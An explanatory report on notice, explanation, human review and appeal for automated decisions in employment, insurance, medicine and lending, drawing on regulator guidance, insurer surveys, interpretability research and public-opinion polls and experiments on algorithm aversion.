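# Transparency and human review of automated decisions in employment, insurance, health and credit

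## Which decisions are at issue and what safeguards people are offered

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to shape decisions that an employee then signs. The software may apply a few fixed rules or use a machine-learning model, which derives its own scoring method from past cases. Employers use it to sort job applications, insurers to decide whether to pay for a treatment, clinicians to help with diagnoses, and lenders to accept or refuse borrowers. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, often does not learn that software was involved or why they were refused, and may find nobody to ask for a review. Lawmakers and regulators have responded with safeguards that range from a notice on an application form to a right of appeal. How much these safeguards can help depends partly on where in the process the software is used.

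### Four decisions

*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of a 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring tool that scores each candidate red, amber or green and shows the manager the score beside the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the tool is officially used only to rank candidates, it in effect filters out those scored red, because nobody weighs their applications after the tool has scored them.

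Suppose a woman is recovering in a rehabilitation clinic after a hip operation. Her insurer enters her age, diagnosis and living situation into software that predicts a discharge date, and an employee of the insurer stops payment on that date. The employee makes the decision, at least formally, on the software's recommendation.

Diagnostic software also makes recommendations. For example, it may read a mammogram and suggest a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast scan looks, before a radiologist makes the diagnosis. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, describes an experiment with such suggestions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless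 of their experience.

A loan application can be decided with less human contact than any of these. For example, a lender's software might score applicants on their repayment history and refuse everyone below a cut-off, without any employee opening the file.

### Recommending and deciding

The ICO's test is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Designing the tool does not count. People choose the weights behind a hiring score, just as they chose the lender's cut-off, long before any particular applicant applies.

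By this test, a single hiring round can contain both kinds of decision. A manager reads and weighs the answers of candidates the tool rates green, but only clicks to confirm a red rating. Human attention therefore goes mostly to candidates with good ratings, although those with poor ratings have more need of a second opinion.

UK law attaches certain rights only to significant decisions that lack meaningful human involvement, so an employer who believes that a tool merely supports its managers has no reason to offer those rights. *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* reports that the regulator, the ICO, contacted 37 employers it thought likely to use automated tools. Most considered it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions applied to them. The ICO concluded that 16 were probably making automated decisions.

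Employers can fairly reply that reading every application would defeat the purpose of a screening tool. The ICO accepts this and lets them either involve a person properly for every candidate or admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards that go with it. The EDPS uses Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that follow a system's recommendation. It proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system, the organisation should treat the system as if it ran alone. That seems the safer default, because offering some rights that were not owed does less harm than leaving a rejected person without any.

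### Three sources of opacity

A decision is opaque when the person it is about cannot find out what it was based on. This may be because the basis is secret, because it is technically complex, or because nobody gave a reason, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Secrecy means that someone knows how the system works but won't disclose it. The EDPS recounts that when Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it and was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements. The remedy is a duty to disclose. Where the software's seller has a real trade secret, that duty can require disclosure to a regulator or court instead of the public.

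Insurers often use models from outside sellers. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a summary by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner of a sixteen-state survey of 93 US health insurers, reports that the insurers had built only 10% of their models entirely by themselves. But 85% of the insurers said that their contracts with third parties contain no terms limiting what regulators may see. Policyholders who ask for the same information may still not get it.

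A model can be opaque even when nobody is hiding anything. It may combine so many inputs that even its builders cannot follow how it reached a result, and publishing the code would not help a refused borrower. One remedy is to use a simpler model that a person can read from top to bottom, such as a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to each case. Cynthia Rudin, whom the EDPS cites, argues for such models wherever the stakes are high. Another is to keep the complex model and add an explanation technique. Two widely used techniques, SHAP and LIME, estimate how far each input pushed a particular result up or down. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the person's data that would have changed the result, for example that the borrower would have got the loan with an income £3,000 higher. The EDPS considers these techniques useful but not a full replacement for a model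 that people can read. It also notes that more accurate models are often harder to explain, so a simpler model may be less accurate.

The third case can arise without any technology. A lender may use a short, published set of rules and still send a rejection letter that gives no reasons. A duty to give reasons fixes this at little cost.

Remedies fail when they address the wrong cause of a problem. If an employer buys a complex model under a confidentiality clause and sends rejected applicants form letters, an order to disclose the model will produce a document the applicants cannot use.

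### Safeguards that a person meets along the way

The first safeguard is notice, in which the organisation tells people that software will take part in the decision. The other safeguards depend on notice because people who do not know that software is involved have no reason to ask about it later. In the Humphreys survey, 36% of insurers said they go beyond the requirements of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US statute on consumer reports, in informing consumers about the collection and use of data in areas such as claims and prior authorization (the insurer's approval before a treatment).

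An opt-out lets people choose, before a decision is made, to be assessed by a person instead of a system. Its value depends on how practical the human assessment is. Few job applicants will choose one that takes six weeks longer. UK law focuses more on what people can do after software has decided. The ICO describes the rules in force since February 2026 as a right of challenge with safeguards, much like the earlier rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

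Human involvement means that a person takes part in the original decision. The decision subject does not ask for it and usually cannot see it, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the manager read the answers or only the colour.

An explanation follows the decision and states why this particular case came out as it did. The EDPS holds that it should let people understand, review and challenge the result. A general description of the system is not enough for that. For example, a borrower can't act on "We consider income and repayment history", but can check "two missed payments last year took your score below our limit" against a bank statement and dispute it.

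Some disputes are about the facts used in a decision, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Correcting the data resolves these disputes, provided the organisation then reruns the decision. About 44% of the insurers surveyed said consumers can challenge or correct data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not cover; for claims decisions the figure was 42%. Correcting data does not help a patient whose records are accurate but whose predicted recovery time is wrong.

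Unlike human involvement in the original decision, an appeal begins after an adverse decision, when the person affected asks for someone to look at the case again. An appeal is useful only if it leads to meaningful human review, in which the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. The legal definition of "meaningful human review" varies between statutes. The review also needs to be quick. If an insurer stops paying for a patient's care on Friday, an answer next month may come after the patient has gone home.

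Opt-out, correction and appeal have no effect until the decision subject uses them. Notice and explanation can be provided without a request, but neither changes a result unless somebody acts on it. These safeguards therefore favour people with time, health and some confidence in dealing with institutions, and a rehabilitation inpatient may have none of these. Only human involvement can help a person who takes no action, though it still works one case at a time.

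### Safeguards on the whole system

Accuracy testing, monitoring and bias audits also protect people who never complain, including those who do not know they have reason to. For example, the EDPS recounts that the health regulator raised concerns in 2018 about cases in which Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a service for patients of Britain's National Health Service, had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. A patient whom software wrongly reassures has no refusal to appeal, so only someone who tests the system or investigates it from outside is likely to find the fault.

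Before a system is used, its developer tests its accuracy by running it on cases with known correct answers and counting the errors. Ideally, the developer counts wrongful denials (refusals of people who met the criteria) separately from wrongful approvals, because the two harm different people. In the Humphreys survey, 69 companies said they document the accuracy of their models' outcomes and 15 said they do not.

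Monitoring continues after launch, mainly to detect drift, which occurs when the people or practices a model deals with change and its scoring method suits the new cases less well than the old. Sixty-three insurers said they test for drift and 25 said they do not. One process in the survey compares new data with old, examines how much each input contributes to the predictions, repeats the fairness checks, tries the model on unseen cases, and assesses whether it still solves the problem it was meant for. Where volumes are high, staff may examine only a sample of decisions. The EDPS warns that sampling finds harm after it has happened, and that errors in unsampled cases may never be found.

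A bias audit compares results between groups, and its outcome depends on the measure used. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Equalised odds requires that the approval rate for qualified people be the same in every group, and that the rate for unqualified people also be the same in every group. If one group of 100 applicants has 60 qualified people and another has 40, a system that approves exactly the qualified people satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity. The insurers named both measures among their methods.

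An auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to. Insurers that lack records of race can estimate it, and the method they cited most often uses first name, surname and address. While 63 companies said they test outcomes for bias, only 32 said they infer such characteristics statistically. Some of the difference may come from insurers that hold the data directly. In hiring, the UK regulator expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* (2026).

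Insurers report adopting system-level safeguards more often than individual ones. In the Humphreys survey, 74% said they had adopted practices to keep their prior authorization systems secure, safe and robust, and 61% said they had adopted practices for notifying consumers and letting them appeal over inaccurate data. These figures are self-reported. Safety here means a low error rate, which gives no remedy to a person affected by an error.

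### How widely organisations use these systems

Survey estimates of the share of employers using AI in hiring range from 27% to 87%. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), from SHRM, the US-based association of human resources professionals, found in December 2025 that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Companies that sell résumé services publish much higher figures. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) put the share of employers using AI in hiring decisions at 73%. Two polls by Resume Genius gave 79%, reported in Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, and 87%, reported in O'Bannon's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026).

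Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the question. "Somewhere in hiring" includes scheduling interviews and writing advertisements. In the poll that Bramwell reports, only 35% used AI to screen or rank applications, the use at issue here. That is far closer to SHRM's 27%, which covers scheduling and job advertisements as well as reading résumés. SHRM's figure has weaknesses too. The sample comes from its research panel, the data are unweighted, and the report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. The figure also counts organisations rather than applicants. Sixty per cent of employers with at least 5,000 staff had AI in human resources, against 33% of those with fewer than 100, so the share of applicants who meet such a system may well be higher than the share of employers who run one.

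For the UK, the ICO cites a poll by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's own figure of 16 out of 37 employers can't be used as a national rate, because the ICO chose employers that already looked likely to use the tools.

Health insurance has better data because the 16 states ran their survey under their powers to examine insurers. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 84% of the 93 companies use AI or machine learning. The 92% in the Humphreys memorandum also includes companies that plan to use it or are exploring it. Both figures count some long-established statistical models as AI.

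Of the 76 companies that sell individual plans, 52 (68%) used or were exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, while only 9 (12%) used or were exploring it to deny them. A system that only approves still sorts people, because the requests it does not approve must wait for someone to read them. The memorandum reports that 29% of prior authorization systems were actually in production, but does not make clear what total this is a share of. Not all such systems judge cases. NORC (2024), a US research organisation, separated administrative tools in health plans from those that make case determinations on fixed inputs and those that adjust their algorithm as data come in. The state survey covered only major medical and student plans, so it left out Medicare plans for older people, which are the most likely payers for a rehabilitation stay like the one above.

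General business statistics are a poor guide to how often diagnosis and lending decisions are automated. According to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, 20.0% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, but this covers every activity, so a bank that scores borrowers counts the same as a shop that generates product descriptions. The EDPS lists medical diagnoses and credit approvals among the decisions that organisations now automate, but it does not estimate how many of these decisions they automate.

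## How transparency and safety protect against different failures

Safety and transparency are separate properties, and a system can have one without the other. An insurer can wrongly refuse fewer patients without telling any of them more about its decisions, or it can explain every refusal in full and still refuse the wrong people.

### Four combinations

Some medical risk scores are both accurate and easy to explain. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) cites a stroke prediction model that performed as well as the most accurate machine-learning algorithms and was as readable as the scoring methods doctors already used. With a model like this, a doctor can explain to a patient why her score is high.

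Software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina can be accurate and opaque. Its developers may know its error rate well from tests on images that doctors have labelled, but nobody can follow the calculation from a photograph's pixels to the diagnosis.

Suppose the insurer that pays for rehabilitation after hip operations replaces its software with a printed table, which says that patients under 80 who live with a partner go home after 14 days. Anyone can read the table and see why payment stopped. But if many of these patients still can't climb stairs on day 14, the limit is too short for them, however clear the table is.

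A system can also be both wrong and opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts that Google used air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter during the 2018 California wildfires. BreezoMeter's proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could tell that the prediction was wrong but could not find out why.

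The retina software shows that an accurate system may offer no explanation, and the printed table shows that an explainable one may be inaccurate. The second point is easier to forget because a good explanation is reassuring. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can be persuasive yet give little evidence that the prediction is reliable. A regulator who has seen only a vendor's explanations therefore does not know how often its system is wrong.

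### Counting the wrongful denials that remain

Simple arithmetic shows how much lower error rates and appeals can each do. Let N be the number of qualified people who apply, e the share of them whom the system wrongly refuses, a the share of those wrongly refused who appeal, and r the chance that an appeal succeeds. The number of wrongful denials left standing is

N × e × (1 − a × r)

Here N × e is the number of errors, and a × r is the share of errors that appeals correct. With 10,000 qualified applicants and an error rate of 10%, the system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, appeals reverse 80 of the wrongful refusals and 920 remain.

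Halving the error rate prevents 500 wrongful denials before anyone has to appeal. Appeals then correct 40 of the other 500, leaving 460. To reach the same total at the original error rate, about two thirds of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal. Better reviewers alone would achieve very little, because the 900 people who never appealed would still be wrongly denied even if every appeal succeeded. These inputs are only illustrative. Real ones are available from records of health insurance appeals, discussed later.

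The accuracy figure a vendor advertises is usually different from e, the share of qualified applicants the system refuses. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 10,000 of them qualify. A system that refuses 1,000 of the qualified applicants and makes no other mistakes is right 99% of the time, but it refuses one in ten qualified applicants.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If 1,000 of the 10,000 qualified applicants have taken career breaks, and the improved system wrongly refuses 500 of them and no other qualified applicants, its error rate is 5% overall but 50% for those with career breaks.

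The formula probably understates the value of appeals in one respect, because it holds e fixed. A run of successful appeals about the same fault may lead the developer to repair it, and then 80 reversals could prevent several hundred later errors. But the formula also counts a payment restored after six months as a full correction, which overstates the value of appeals.

### What a low error rate does not give

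The improvement makes wrongful refusals rarer, but it doesn't help the 460 people who are still wrongly refused a loan. They get no reason for the refusal, so they can't tell whether the system used a wrong fact about them or a bad rule, and nobody has heard their side. The formula leaves out people whom the system refuses correctly, although they too may want a reason, if only to learn what to change before they apply again.

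In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) bases such a right on this kind of need. She argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to present their interests and values to decision-makers and to adjust their conduct to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid. Opacity threatens it, and in her view institutions can protect it without an excessive burden by giving both causal and normative explanations. For a refused borrower, the causal explanation might be that two missed payments took her score below the lender's minimum. The normative explanation would be the lender's reason for treating two missed payments as grounds for refusal.

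Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that someone who decides about other people owes them due consideration, which requires sensitivity to their moral claims about how the decision should be made. Relying on a black box, a model whose workings nobody can inspect or follow, often interferes with that. On this view, an employer can wrong an applicant even when the rejection is correct, because the employer cannot tell whether the score took account of what it should have. Considering applicants' claims when choosing and testing the tool meets this duty only partly at best, since it covers only the claims the employer foresaw.

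The argument also has a political version. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* denies that one exists in most cases, and it argues against a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, which is what a refused applicant would want. Cordasco and Véliz challenge the argument that people need explanations to advocate for themselves. An explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is true and they can check it, but demanding such explanations makes some decisions worse, because nobody can fix the criteria in advance. For example,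 a company hiring someone to run a new department may learn what it needs only by meeting candidates. If it had to justify each refusal on grounds that an outsider could verify, it would probably fall back on years of experience and choose badly. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular settings.

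If they are right, the strength of a person's claim to an explanation depends on the kind of decision. It is weak when an employer chooses the head of a new department and strong for insurance decisions, where the policy states the criteria before anyone falls ill. Loan decisions fall in between, but closer to insurance, because a lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off has already settled its criteria.

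Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, would allow opaque software to support someone who can explain the decision herself. He would avoid uses in which software largely replaces human decision-making and people only check its output. This puts a heavy burden on the person deciding, who needs her own reasons for the decision. A hiring manager who glances at the applications scored red and rejects them does not have such reasons.

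### Whether explanation costs accuracy

Much of this dispute would disappear if interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow, were as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin argues that they usually can be when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts such as age, income or past offences. She uses this claim to support her call for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

One of her examples is an algorithm called CORELS, which builds short lists of if-then rules. It searches for the list that minimises

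(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of error. On records from Broward County, Florida, the search produced three rules. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this list was as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that requires more than 130 factors.

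The length of the COMPAS form makes typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Rudin says that such errors have sometimes determined who gets bail. Someone who can see which entries produced a score might spot the wrong one, and this is the most direct way transparency improves safety.

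Transparency can also help developers. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where different algorithms run on the same fixed data differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could understand its models, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data was produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin also describes a neural network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. She argues that an interpretable model would have revealed this immediately.

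Her claim has limits. A model may be as accurate as COMPAS, but both could be too inaccurate to decide anyone's liberty. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. She also said she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but that is one researcher's experience up to 2018.

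More recent evidence that explanation does not reduce accuracy can be weaker than it looks. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included any explanation method. Those studies averaged 0.916 for how closely the software's outline of a tumour matched the reference outline, against 0.891 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.498). However, most of them had added a heat map to a finished model, which does not change the model and so could hardly have made its outlines worse. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about models built to be readable.

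Rudin sharply criticizes such after-the-fact explanations, pointing out that if one matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. It can also mislead when the two models agree. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of those predictions using race, and a black man's bad score would then be attributed to his race, although the first model never used it. He would then contest a ground that played no direct part in the decision.

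*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and software more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. That seems plausible for a doctor, who can check the explanation against test results and an examination. A borrower who is refused credit is in a worse position, because she bases her appeal on a single explanation and has no independent way to discover whether it is the one in ten that is wrong.

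Where a trade-off between accuracy and transparency is in doubt, Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers and regulators could then see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds. This modest proposal deserves more attention than her headline demand. A stronger proposal of hers would forbid black boxes that add no accuracy. When a black box is much more accurate, someone still has to choose between accuracy and transparency, and experiments discussed later test which the public would prefer.

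### Validation before explanation in medicine

Explanation requirements meet the most resistance in medicine, for reasons that are hard to dismiss. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Both drugs came into use because they helped patients. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

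On this view, hospitals should check whether a system has outperformed the available alternatives in proper tests, use it only for the tasks on which it was tested, and keep monitoring it. Preferring readable models can lead to more deaths. If a simple model misses 8% of cancers and a complex one misses 5%, the simple model misses 300 more among 10,000 patients with cancer.

Explanations might make a system less safe. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in health, and her co-authors accept that explanation techniques can help people study how a system behaves in general. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and her co-authors reject these techniques for individual cases, where users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi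 cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they were shown a model's formula than when they were not. She would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

In a well-known case, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. The records were correct, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have sent away people in danger. Advocates of readable models take this as proof that people must be able to inspect a model. Their opponents reply that the model accurately predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who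 can go home, which validation on that decision should prevent.

The reply correctly locates the mistake but overstates how well the remedy would work. More testing on old records would have confirmed the low scores, because the asthma patients in those records did survive. A trial that sent low-scoring patients home would have revealed the problem by harming some of them. Reading the model revealed it at lower cost and with less risk to patients.

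Cinà and colleagues accept that explanation cannot replace testing, but they argue that hospitals need not choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and go out of date. Explanations can weed out an implausible model before a trial begins. They also think the comparison with drugs is poor, since hospitals already require trained operators for complex equipment such as X-ray machines, so that someone understands how it can fail. They respond to Ghassemi's doubt about individual cases by arguing that much depends on the data. A doctor can assess a flagged glucose level, but a highlighted patch of an image may mean nothing to her. This answer applies well to lending and insurance, where most inputs are facts with plain meanings.

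The medical argument applies less well to employment, credit and insurance. A biopsy can eventually show whether the software was right about a tumour, but an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved. This makes e much harder to measure for such refusals, and "validated accuracy" may rest largely on the people the system accepted. The parties' interests can also conflict. Doctor and patient both want a correct diagnosis, but an insurer saves money when nobody appeals a wrongful denial.

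### Disclosing code and the risk of gaming

*Accountable Algorithms* (2016), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors, argues that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding decision-makers to account. It is hard to tell which software is running in any particular instance. An organisation could publish one program and use another, or, as a post on the LSE blog puts it, decide "on a whim". Even with the right code and data, a sceptical outsider may be unable to work out the basis of a decision.

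Publication does not guarantee that anyone will find the faults. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the OpenSSL code in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on that code, and anyone could read it, but nobody identified the flaw until 2014. Transparency therefore improves safety only if someone with the skill and a reason to look for faults does so.

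Disclosure may be unnecessary because other techniques can establish some of the same facts. For example, a lender could lodge a cryptographic commitment, a sealed digital fingerprint of its rule, before it takes any applications. It could later prove, without revealing the rule, that it had applied it to every applicant. This would catch a lender that made exceptions for friends. But it would not show that the rule was good, or give a refused applicant a reason she could contest.

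Besides exposing trade secrets, disclosure can make a system less effective. *Accountable Algorithms* gives the example of systems that select people or packages for extra security checks, which would work less well if people knew the criteria and changed their behavior to avoid selection. The problem is milder in hiring, where applicants who learn that a tool counts certain keywords will repeat them and make the tool worse at finding good candidates.

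Rudin responds that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people have to become more creditworthy to raise it, and the lender should welcome that. This argument holds when an input is part of what the lender cares about, such as existing debt, but fails when the input is only correlated with what matters. For example, repeating a keyword in a job application doesn't make someone a better accountant, and a smuggler who knows which parcels attract attention will change the wrapping and keep the contents.

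The gaming objection is much weaker against telling people why they were refused. A borrower who learns that two missed payments led to her refusal cannot go back and make them on time. Outsiders might reconstruct the scoring method by pooling enough of these reasons, but that would take effort and many refusals. Publishing error rates is even safer, since knowing that a tool wrongly refuses one qualified applicant in ten doesn't help anyone cheat it. Even an organisation with a real gaming problem can publish those rates and give its code to an auditor or regulator, and it still owes each person it refuses the reasons for its decision.

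## Surveys and experiments on why people resist automated decisions

Most Americans say they want to know when software is used to judge them, and very few want it to decide alone. Surveys measure how common these views are but explain much less about why people hold them. Experiments come closer to the reasons, but many of them ask volunteers to make forecasts and let them accept or ignore a machine's advice, a choice that a borrower who has been refused a loan doesn't have.

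### Attitudes to AI in hiring, lending, insurance and medical care

In July and August 2026, a Rutgers-led team surveyed 5,154 US adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who gets priority for a medical procedure, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part in those decisions. Some would accept it as an assistant (34% in hiring and 26% in parole). The sample was not random, and the researchers reweighted it to match the population, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

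Older polls on hiring found similar resistance. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 71% opposed AI making a final hiring decision, 7% favoured it and 22% were not sure. Views on letting AI review applications were more mixed. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* (2024) describes a survey of 2,022 adults. According to the digital rights group EFF, 72% said they would be uncomfortable with a job interview that AI screened and graded, including 45% who said "very uncomfortable".

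The best figures on lending are in Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), which covers a nationally representative sample of 4,073 adults. Only 20% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable with "AI that approves or denies ...", and 46% said they would be very uncomfortable. By comparison, 62% were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed.

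Two other questions in that survey show how much the wording matters. A third of respondents were comfortable with AI that sets a loan's interest rate "based on your credit score, income, and shopping patterns", and 28% with an algorithm that sets car insurance premiums from data the car collects. Someone who objects to a lender studying her shopping may not mind software that scores her repayments. Asked which kinds of data they would be comfortable with AI using for financial decisions about them, 40% of respondents chose "None of the above", the most common answer. Some of the discomfort is therefore about surveillance, and people might also feel it if a human underwriter used the same data.

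The evidence on insurance is weaker. Insurity, which sells software to insurers, reports in *Consumer Support for AI in P&C Insurance Nearly Doubles in 2026* (2026) that only a third of about 1,000 adults trust AI-driven insurance decisions, while 26% need more information before forming an opinion. Insurity has a commercial interest in such figures, although this low level of trust does not favor its products.

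In medicine, people mainly want to be told when AI is used. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 72% think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. The share who want to be told is 81% for diagnosis and 56% for scheduling an appointment. Most (63%) would like more say over whether AI is used, and 21% are comfortable with the say they have. Nearly half (46%) could not tell whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, so many respondents were giving opinions about something they had no way to observe.

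### What a stated attitude measures

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as accurate as a human's. Most survey answers are not evidence of algorithm aversion in this sense, because people who dislike automated mortgage decisions, for example, may assume that the software makes many mistakes. When Consumer Reports asked about the biggest risks of AI in financial services, the most common answer was errors, chosen by 45% of respondents.

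A poll described in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whom they would rely on to read medical scans "if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human". 3% chose AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, takes the 81% as a sign of distrust, but that seems too quick. Respondents were told that the tool was more accurate than a human, but not that it was more accurate than the two together. A patient could sensibly want both if she thinks each catches some of what the other misses, especially since the question attached no cost or delay to the second opinion. Only the 14% clearly rejected the more accurate reader.

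People may also react differently to a real decision than to an imagined one. Among people who said they had encountered an automated credit decision, Consumer Reports found that 37% felt generally positive about it, 34% felt negative and 29% had no opinion. The positive share is much higher than the 20% for mortgages. But the question did not cover whether the lender had approved the credit, and people who were approved have an obvious reason to feel positive. A mortgage decision also matters more than most other credit decisions.

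General opinions about AI partly reflect opinions about whoever is responsible for it. According to Rutgers, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Changes in the quality of loan software do not explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. A more accurate hiring tool will not reassure an applicant who distrusts the employer.

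There is little sign that resistance fades as people get used to the technology. Consumer Reports compared people who had used an AI chatbot in the past three months with those who had not. Of the users, 47% would be very comfortable with AI that finds the fastest way home through traffic, against 25% of non-users. For an algorithm that sets their car insurance premium, the figures were 6% and 4%. Openness to AI in medical care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026, according to an Ohio State University survey reported in Becker's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* (2026).

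People also distinguish between accuracy and fairness. YouGov (2026) found that 47% of US adults trust AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. In the 2023 hiring survey, nearly half thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, yet 71% did not want it making the final decision, according to Construction Dive. Pew Research Center reported that the most common reason people gave for avoiding an employer that uses AI in hiring was that AI would miss the human factor, while the most common reason for applying anyway was that it would be objective or fair. In an earlier Pew survey, 36% of those who objected to automated CV screening said it removes the human element, according to iTnews' *Algorithms viewed as 'unfair' by consumers*.

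These answers are compatible. People may want a manager to treat every applicant identically and also to notice what is unusual about one of them, even though a manager who does the first may fail to do the second. But a phrase like "the human factor" could mean several things, and it is hard to tell from a poll which one respondents mean.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested one possible reason people resist automated decisions in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, such as how well students would do. Others watched a human forecaster, both, or neither. All then chose whether to tie their earnings to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's.

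People who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. If they had cared only about accuracy, seeing this should have made them more likely to choose the algorithm. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

This resistance may be partly reasonable, because a person might learn from a mistake while a fixed formula will repeat it. But participants who chose the worse forecaster gave up money. The resistance also gives organisations an incentive to withhold error rates, because an insurer that publishes an honest figure may lose public support to one that publishes nothing.

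### Losing control of the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers gave participants in a paid forecasting task a choice between using their own forecasts and using an imperfect algorithm's. Far more chose the algorithm when they could change its forecasts, even if only slightly. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that people cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

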